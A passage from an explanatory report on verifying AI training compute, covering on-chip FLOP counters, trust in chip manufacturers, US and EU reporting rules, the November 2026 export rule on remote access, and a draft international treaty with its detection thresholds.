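The total is an upper limit because it includes everything a contributing chip did during its session, even work the output did not depend on. It can still leave out work that never led to a message, such as failed attempts to write reasoning examples for training.

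A prover could restart the FLOP count by bringing in earlier work as outside data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's confirmation of where the data came from or proof that the data's hash was recorded some months earlier. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a prover would need about 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP through repeated restarts.

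The scheme assumes that each interlock can count its own chip's operations correctly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock could use the chip's performance counters, read the chip's code, or estimate the count from the chip's power use. Using the counters means relying on the AI chip again, and estimates from power use have the same errors as method B.

### Smaller errors and fewer sensors

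Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of the technical methods they examined. A reliable certificate would give the actual hours each job took, so the verifier could balance the chip-hours without assuming an MFU. The verifier also would not need a current probe on every chip or reference recordings of every kind of work.

Chip records would also help if dangerous models came to need less computing. Each chip's log is equally detailed however few chips a job uses, while power readings for a whole building reveal less about small jobs than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring each chip keeps working as an agreement's compute threshold falls, though more facilities would need monitoring and the cost would rise.

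### Whether rivals can trust the chip

These advantages all depend on the chip working as its designer claims. In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would have to rely on chips designed by a company from the other side. A manufacturer could build in a way to forge records, steal secrets or sabotage the chips. It also normally holds the keys used to approve new firmware.

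The verifier could have the manufacturer's keys revoked and inspect the hardware. Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Even if the scans matched the declared design perfectly, experts would still have to search that design for hidden functions. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that avoids much of this work because it does not require any chip that both sides trust.

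Honest manufacturers also make mistakes, and researchers have repeatedly broken commercial secure hardware. Baker and colleagues write that chip companies have an incentive to put speed and early release ahead of security. Companies can fix some flaws with new firmware, but they cannot change circuits or permanently stored code after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A flaw in a separate monitoring device would be much cheaper to correct, because the AI chip could stay in use.

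### The wait for new chips

Most of these designs need features that installed chips lack. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guarantee processors to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in late 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate of five and a half to eight years.

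Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build this decade. They think fitting the components to existing servers, or repurposing processors already in them, could take two to four years if it proves straightforward. An agreement that took effect earlier would have to rely on external measurements and re-execution for most chips.

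### Fear of remote shut-off

Some proposals would use the same hardware to stop a chip from working. The chip would need a new licence every few weeks or months, and a regulator could withhold it after a violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the main objection political, because whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's computing during an unrelated dispute.

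Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve each change to the rules. If a change needed signatures from four of six states, no single state could impose it. The number of signatures required would be hard to negotiate. A state that feared a shut-off would want a high number, but a high number would also make it easier for a violator and its allies to block a security update.

An agreement can have signed records without giving the verifier this power. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a few of the prover's own chips issue the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would then know about every licence but could not refuse one. Someone might still sabotage those few chips, so the prover would need to keep backups in secure places.

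### What exists in 2026

Chips with Confidential Computing are already on sale. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, paired with recent Intel processors that have a matching feature. These products protect customers' data on rented machines. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed Nvidia's version in April 2025, it worked within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A year later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against the most capable attackers, still found gaps in commercial AI chips.

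The supporting software is also incomplete. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a common format for the signed statements that chips produce, and for tools that can monitor a confidential job without exposing its contents.

Some parts of the approach have worked in practice. The UK AI Security Institute used existing Confidential Computing products in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety tests on confidential material. Developers have also released open-source software that produces a limited form of signed training record. Both rely on the hardware that Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to break. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip FLOP counters and guarantee processors as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, although Petrie and Aarne mention an early device that measures power from outside the chip.

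Other tests check where a chip is, which helps to confirm a declared cluster. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software to indicate which country a chip is in, but it had not yet released the software (The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method that does not need a manufacturer's key. In one test, the method used 169 internet measurement points to place a B200 server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rule out all 11 false locations. Neither system records what the chip computes.

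The most relevant test of a combined system is under way at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. A replacement control board checks the server's firmware before startup and signs power readings. The processors and AI chips sign records of the loaded software. Another computer in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs.

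The institute's team will try to defeat the system, for example by replacing firmware, forging signed records and falsifying power readings. Lucid Computing does not see the test plan in advance, and the two organisations have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026, says the testbed is operating.

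Lucid Computing has so far described a design and its targets but has given no test results. It calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. One target is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. For the example cluster, a consistent 10% error would be about 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over three months, slightly more than the 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that the completeness check would have to detect under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

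## Compute reporting duties in existing law

Governments have started to write reporting rules before monitoring equipment has matured. The United States and the European Union have each tried to make AI developers report large training runs. Since November 2026, US export rules have also made chip sellers and overseas data centres responsible for who uses their computing power. All of these rules start from figures that the companies supply themselves.

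### Quarterly reports to the US Commerce Department

In October 2023, President Biden signed an order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

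BIS then proposed to make the reports regular, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). US citizens, residents and organisations would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they had done either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- run a training job of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
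- acquire or build a cluster with a peak speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, joined by links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

After each notification, BIS would have sent questions about the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them and how the model performed in safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and 14 days to correct an incomplete reply. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

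BIS would have checked that the answers were complete, but the proposal had no procedure for checking that they were true. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but BIS chose to rely on written questions. It promised to keep the answers confidential.

These thresholds were so high that the operator of the example cluster from the discussion of chip-hours would have had nothing to report. The cluster's 100,000 chips have a combined peak speed of exactly 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and the rule applied only above that speed. Its training run used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which was below the threshold for training runs. For H100s, the cluster threshold is about 101,000 chips at their 16-bit speed but 50,500 at their 8-bit speed, and the proposal did not specify which speed to use.

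President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. The revocation left the proposed rule, which AGORA still listed as unfinished in November 2024, without the order it was meant to carry out, and the quarterly reports never began.

### The EU's threshold and its margin of error

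The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models that companies put on the EU market. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the US figure. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

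The EU threshold applies to all the training behind a model, whereas the US proposal referred to a single run. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and any fine-tuning meant to improve the model before release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow providers to estimate this total in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, or calculate the operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

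That margin is reasonable for deciding which models deserve attention. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> and be slightly over the limit, but the difference is little indication of how dangerous the model is. Compute accounting needs more precision, because in the example cluster 30% of three months' training would be 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, almost three times the amount the completeness check would have to detect under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>.

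The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand a provider's technical documentation, which must include the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. It can also evaluate the model and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The documentation could expose some false figures. If a provider claimed 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from 25 million chip-hours on the example cluster, the chips would have had to run at 89% of their peak speed, which is implausible for a large training run. But a provider who prepares all the figures together can easily make them agree, and the Act does not provide for anyone else to meter the chips.

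### One training run, counted six ways

A model's compute total depends heavily on what the rule includes. Suppose the developer of the example model, which has 500 billion weights, abandoned a first attempt a fifth of the way through and then completed the final run. Part of the training text came from a teacher, an older model with a trillion weights, which generated 10 trillion tokens. The developer kept half of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so each half took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training the teacher on 20 trillion tokens had taken 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

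| Work included | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 8.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Synthetic text that the developer used | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Synthetic text that it threw away | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The abandoned attempt | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 12.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
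| Training the teacher | 12.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 24.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The US proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. The compute in the first two rows might therefore have counted together, for a total just below the threshold. Generating synthetic data probably fell outside the definition, because the teacher model does not learn from the text it generates, and the abandoned attempt was a separate run. The developer could therefore have reported nothing about this model.

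The EU total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. The example model is far above the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> under any counting method, but a project a tenth of the size would exceed it only if the discarded text were counted.

Repeated operations cause a similar problem. The Federal Register notice specified that a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations, but did not address operations that a program repeats to save memory. If the developer repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform 1.07 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the final run alone, enough to require a report.

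When one company fine-tunes another's model, who should report depends partly on how much compute the fine-tuning uses. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third as much compute as went into the original. In the example, a third would be about 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times what the fine-tuning used.

Distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another (the teacher), is harder to count fairly. The new model may get much of its ability from the teacher, which is a reason to include the teacher's training in the new model's count. But if a developer used the same teacher for ten models and included its training each time, the reports would show 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training that was done only once.

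A rule about a model's abilities and a compute balance for a cluster therefore need different totals. The rule might count the teacher's training compute towards every model trained from it and leave out the abandoned attempt, which contributed nothing to the final model. The cluster's balance has to count the teacher's training once, in the months when it took place, and include the abandoned attempt, which used about 11 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed.

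Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that ambiguities like these create loopholes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards that would be hard to game, work consistently across companies and countries, and not discourage developers from reducing risks. Counting all compute can conflict with the last aim, because a developer just below a threshold has a reason to do less safety training if that training counts towards it. A cluster balance can avoid this conflict by listing safety training as a declared job without counting it towards any limit on the model.

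### The export rule of November 2026

US export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but these restrictions did not cover renting those companies time on chips elsewhere. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Operators there built data centres to sell computing to Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

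The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect when BIS published it on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Companies must already comply, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

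An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The restricted companies are those with headquarters, or a parent company with headquarters, in Macau or one of the embargoed countries. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

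$$\text{TPP} = 989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports TechCrunch's estimate of about 750. Using 8-bit numbers gives almost the same TPP, because the H100 processes them twice as fast. Using TPP thus avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 proposal, where the choice of number format could double the size of a permitted cluster.

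The new threshold is also more than a hundred times lower than the one for clusters in that proposal. A customer that stayed just below it and ran the chips at 40% of their 16-bit peak could do about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, slightly less than the EU threshold for a single model. Data centres that work as one pooled resource count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting its chips between linked sites. The rule might still not cover a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators.

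The rule also applies if a foreign data centre starts providing this much computing to a restricted company after its chips are delivered, even years later. The operator or another party to the transfer must then obtain a licence. Operators that started before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

### What exporters and operators have to report

The new licence requirement for data centres depends on what the exporter knows, so BIS expects exporters to collect and keep records. They have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

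A separate part of the rule requires monthly reports. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. They can skip the licence if the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States, provided that somebody reports the transaction to BIS. Morrison Foerster place this duty on the exporter, or on whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain:

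- the companies involved and their ultimate parents;
- the destination and any further users;
- the product, its export classification and its TPP;
- the quantity and the date of the transaction.

The reports are due on the first business day of the following month. They could give BIS a running count of chips sent to US companies in the five countries, which would help with the hidden-cluster check. They do not cover how the chips are used after they arrive.

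One exemption does depend on what the chips compute. Operators need no licence for computing that restricted companies use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows its users. The exemption relies on an online report that the company claiming it must file with BIS. Verifying exclusive use would take an accuracy check, to confirm that the chips ran a recommender system, and a completeness check, to confirm that they ran nothing else.

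According to a survey of the year's rules on Mondaq, a legal news site, the civil penalty for breaking export controls is up to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a sale of 750 H100s at $30,000 each, twice the value would be $45 million. The US Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

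The legal basis is less secure than the penalties suggest. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS also claims that some of these services have been illegal since 2023, which may surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice. If a court decided that providing computing is not an export, BIS could still regulate chip sales but would have less power over operators who already own the chips.

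### Knowing where the chips are

A sales report records a chip's intended destination. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would make BIS require a way to track the location of exported advanced chips. Mondaq reports that senators added a companion version and two other export-control bills to their annual defence bill. These proposals will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

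Location tracking could reveal that chips sold to a data centre in Malaysia had moved to China. But it cannot show whether a chip still in Malaysia is used by a local company or rented to a Chinese developer.

The United States briefly had a broader duty. Under a programme in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, approved companies would have had to notify BIS 60 days before building data centres in new countries. Some could have placed no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a group of favoured countries, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. To comply, a company would have had to count its computing power worldwide. BIS never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

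*Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a Future of Life Institute submission, recommended adding a chip registry to the proposed quarterly reports so that the government could track large collections of hardware. It also asked for a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, who might know about workloads that their employer had left out of its report.

Malaysia may collect more relevant data. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures could show roughly how heavily a facility was using its chips. The facility would also have to report its jobs before anyone could check whether they explained its power use.

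### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues proposed using cloud companies' billing records to estimate how much computing each customer could have done. Biden's order took up part of this idea by telling the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models that could support cyberattacks. Providers' records also matter under the November 2026 export rule, which requires operators to show who their customers are.

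The rule may require providers to look beyond the company that pays them. Holland & Knight explains that the rule can cover a customer in an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that providers may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, and that existing contracts may not entitle providers to this information. Providers could add this right to new contracts, but they would usually still depend on the customer's answers.

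BIS's explanation of an older export control comes slightly closer to compute accounting. In BIS's view, an exporter needs a licence if a restricted company will be the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute. The result depends on whether "total compute" means capacity or actual use. Suppose a company rents 45% of the chips and runs them constantly, while the other 55% are busy half the time. It has less than half of the capacity but accounts for 62% of the actual use.

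A single provider also sees only part of a customer's computing. If a developer used 40 million chip-hours at each of three companies, on chips like those in the example and at 40% of peak speed, each company would record less than 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the total would be 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The twice-yearly totals described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would let BIS add these records together if the developer used the same identity with each company.

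Cloud records are most reliable when the provider has no interest in hiding the customer's work. Providers for the largest AI projects often do have such an interest, because some developers own their data centres and some cloud companies invest in the developers they serve. Under a treaty, the provider might also belong to the same prover as the developer. Inspectors would then have to treat its invoices as another declaration, and would want a meter reading to check them against.

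### Whether any rule covers a whole cluster

The table compares the two main attempts to regulate training with the parts of the export rule that concern data centres and shipments.

| Rule and status | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | When | How the authority can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024, never in force | US companies and individuals, to BIS | A run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or a cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> per second | Every quarter | Follow-up questions |
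| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Model providers, to the Commission | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training for one model | Within two weeks | Documents and tests of the model |
| US data-centre licences, in force | Exporters and operators, to BIS | More than 12 million TPP for restricted companies | Before supplying the chips or computing | Licence review and customer records |
| US shipment reports, in force | Exporters and others who transfer chips, to BIS | Chips for US companies in five countries | Every month | Records of the transaction |

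None of these rules requires an operator to account for everything a cluster did. In the example, the chips were active for a total of 66.7 million hours in a month. The EU documentation would cover the 55.6 million hours of training, but no rule in the table would require the operator to list the 11.1 million hours of inference.

In the chip-hour example, the operator could hide the secret run by training its declared model faster than it reported. It could give the Commission the correct FLOP for the declared model and still say that the training took 55.6 million chip-hours. The secret run might itself break the law, depending on what the operator did with the resulting model. But the operator would not have to report a total for the cluster, so omitting the run would leave no visible gap in its reports.

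To close that gap, a law would have to cover the cluster as well as models and customers. For each reporting period, the operator would declare how many chips it had and how long they were active, and list every job, including inference, experiments and failed runs. An independent party would need to measure the active hours. The law would also have to specify one method of counting, require operators to keep enough records for inspectors to re-run a sample of jobs, and limit how much computing may remain unexplained.

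Existing reports could supply some of the information needed for compute accounting. Shipment reports could help establish the number of chips, cloud invoices could list the customers, and the EU's documentation could describe the largest training runs. However, different companies hold these records and send them to different authorities, often under confidentiality rules. The Federal Register notice, for example, would have placed companies' answers under a law that generally forbids the US government to disclose them. An international verifier would need a legal right to see the records, or at least to test them inside a trusted cluster.

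## A draft treaty and what enforcing it would require

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would cover whole clusters instead of particular models or customers. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task until there is a safe way to do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

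### Declared sites and the 16-chip limit

Under the draft, any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or have connections faster than 25 Gbit/s between machines. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The US export rule of November 2026 has a threshold about 47 times as high.

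Each state would have 120 days to bring these chips into declared sites and give the technical body a register of them. The register would list where the chips are, their type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

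The table gives the drafters' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the draft's two main training thresholds, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. It also shows by when the drafters would want authorities to have found each cluster.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target date | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
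| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

For most cluster sizes, the target date allows about as much time as the cluster would need to complete a banned run. But the schedule does not match the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register even the smallest covered clusters.

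These figures also make the hidden-cluster check much harder than in the RAND framework. Baker and colleagues aimed to detect work that would occupy thousands of chips for several months, but 1,000 hidden chips could break the draft treaty in 12 days. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

### What training the draft would allow

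Training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no permission. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the state would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The drafters' commentary contradicts this by describing runs in the same range as requiring reports but not approval.

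The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that level by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not modify them heavily, because the draft also bans post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training.

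The draft treaty's definition of FLOP settles one ambiguity in existing law by counting operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the chips used, whichever gives the higher number. It leaves open whether the compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it is not, a developer could give an old model twelve rounds of post-training at 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each, exceeding 10<sup>23</sup> in total, without having to report any of them.

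The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the treaty. Its articles on training (Article IV) and chip use (Article VII) differ from the paper's in ways that affect enforcement.

| | November 2025 paper | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a run between the thresholds | US and Chinese inspectors, in writing | An international agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
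| Who receives the details of the run | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Where inspectors re-run declared work | Unspecified | At an agency facility |
| Remote switch-off of chips | Listed as an option | Not listed |

### Thresholds smaller than the error

The example cluster from the discussion of chip-hours has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A run of F FLOP takes up this share of the cluster's capacity:

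$$\text{share} = \frac{F}{N \, r \, u \, t}$$

Here N is the number of chips, r their peak speed, u their utilisation and t the number of seconds in the period. The table assumes 40% utilisation and a 30-day month. Its last row shows the amount that the completeness check would have to detect under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Size of run | Chip-hours | Time on the whole cluster | Share of a month's capacity |
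|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 6,900 | 4 minutes | 0.01% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 69,000 | 42 minutes | 0.1% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 694,000 | 6.9 hours | 1% |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 17.4 million | 7.2 days | 24% |

No balance of chip-hours is likely to be accurate enough for the first three rows. Detecting a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP nine times out of ten, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would require a standard deviation of about 0.27% of the month's capacity. Detecting a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would require about 0.003%. The IAEA expects about 1% at reprocessing plants, where operators can measure the material itself.

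The treaty would also make the balance harder to check. The cluster could no longer do its large training run, so almost all its declared work would be inference, and the efficiency of inference varies widely. If the cluster achieved 30% utilisation but the verifier assumed 29.6%, the verifier would credit the declared work with more chip-hours than it used. Over a month, the excess would be more than enough for a banned run. If the prover could also make working chips look idle, the 5.3 million chip-hours that the example cluster spent idle would be enough for seven such runs.

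Smaller clusters are easier to check. With a standard deviation of 1%, a monthly balance could detect a banned run in a cluster of up to about 27,000 chips. At 10%, the limit falls to about 2,700. Closing the balance every day would help detect a run done quickly, because the run's 694,000 chip-hours are 29% of the example cluster's daily capacity. But a prover could spread the run over a year and use only 0.08% of the capacity.

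### What the verifier needs beyond a balance

To supplement a balance, the draft permits resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip features, re-running declared work, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

Re-running samples can still work at these thresholds. To cover a banned run with invented inference, the prover in the example would have to falsify about 1% of the month's records. If the verifier selected records in proportion to the computing they claimed and every check worked perfectly, about 440 checks would have a 99% chance of finding a false one. Detecting a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with the same probability would take about 44,000 checks. But a prover that did its inference faster than it reported would not need to falsify any answers, so the verifier would also need evidence of what the chips were doing at the time.

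Power measurements could provide some of that evidence. But in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the hidden run made up 90% of the AI load. A prover could use a tenth of the chips, which would produce a much weaker signal, and still finish a banned run in about three days.

Restricting the hardware looks more promising. The draft would let the technical body limit the connections between chips, their speed or the number formats they can use. If engineers divided the cluster into groups of 128 chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, one group at 40% utilisation would take 226 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, giving inspectors months to notice. The same group could reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 23 days and 10<sup>22</sup> in just over two, so the restriction protects the main ban much better than it protects the lower thresholds. The draft also prohibits research into training across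 slow connections, because such training could defeat the restriction.

If the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. The drafters expect that, until monitoring technology matures, operators would need to have inspectors on site continuously or keep their chips off. No one has yet tested the proposed methods together on a large cluster, so a strict inspector could shut down much of the world's AI computing on the treaty's first day, while a lenient one would have to accept some uncertainty. The draft does not define how much uncertainty is acceptable.

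The verifier would also need human sources, because a whistleblower could reveal a seven-hour run that looked like ordinary work on every meter. The draft protects employees, contractors and officials who report violations, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them and offers them asylum.

### Declarations, records and access

The draft sets deadlines for chip registers and reports on training runs, but it does not set any for declarations of everyday work. It lists those declarations only as one method the technical body may choose. An enforceable agreement would have to make them compulsory and specify their contents. For each job, the verifier would need to know:

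- which chips ran it, and when it started and stopped;
- who ordered it;
- the model, software and number formats;
- the expected number of operations;
- for training, the data and the model it started from.

The declaration should also cover idle periods and equipment failures, because unexplained gaps are useful to a cheat.

The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month. Compute accounting would have to be much faster, because the example cluster could complete a banned run overnight. An operator should therefore declare a job before it starts and hand over hashes while it runs. A monthly list could still expose a violation, but by then the prover might have copied the model elsewhere.

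Operators would have to keep the underlying files at least until the verifier had finished checking them and resolved any dispute. The draft does not specify a retention period.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each state, for suspected sites outside routine monitoring. The state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another state may watch the site and search anyone leaving. A day is long enough to delete a model or finish training one, although moving thousands of chips unnoticed would be difficult. Challenge inspections are therefore better for finding hidden hardware than for establishing what it was used for.

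The approval rule is a more serious weakness because a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, the IAEA's Board did not need North Korea's consent to refer the country to the Security Council in 1993.

### When the figures do not match

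A mismatch could come from a broken meter, a software error or a secret job. How often it indicates cheating depends on how common cheating is:

$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this formula, π is the share of operators who cheat, d is the chance that a cheating operator triggers an alarm, and f is the chance that an honest operator does. Suppose 2% of operators cheat, and the check raises an alarm for 90% of them and for 5% of honest operators. Only 27% of alarms would then involve cheating. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance that the operator was cheating would rise to 87%.

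The second check has to use a different method, because recalculating the same balance will repeat the mistake if the verifier has assumed the wrong utilisation. Re-running some of the jobs or inspecting the chips could give independent evidence. An honest operator can also often show what went wrong. The Nvidia lab that had left a debugging option on could have demonstrated the slowdown by switching it on again.

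Any state can raise a concern under the draft. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can help settle the matter. The draft does not define what counts as a discrepancy or what evidence would resolve one. Baker and colleagues suggest responses to unexplained chip-hours, ranging from a request for clarification to an order to switch chips off. Those responses could fill some of that gap if the agreement set a time limit for each.

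Operators should also report equipment failures when they happen, so that inspectors can compare the reported failure rate with the normal rate for that equipment. If the agreement allows a small amount of unexplained computing before penalties begin, a single allowance should cover all of a state's clusters. With a separate allowance for each cluster, a prover could stay within every limit and still accumulate a large amount of unexplained computing.

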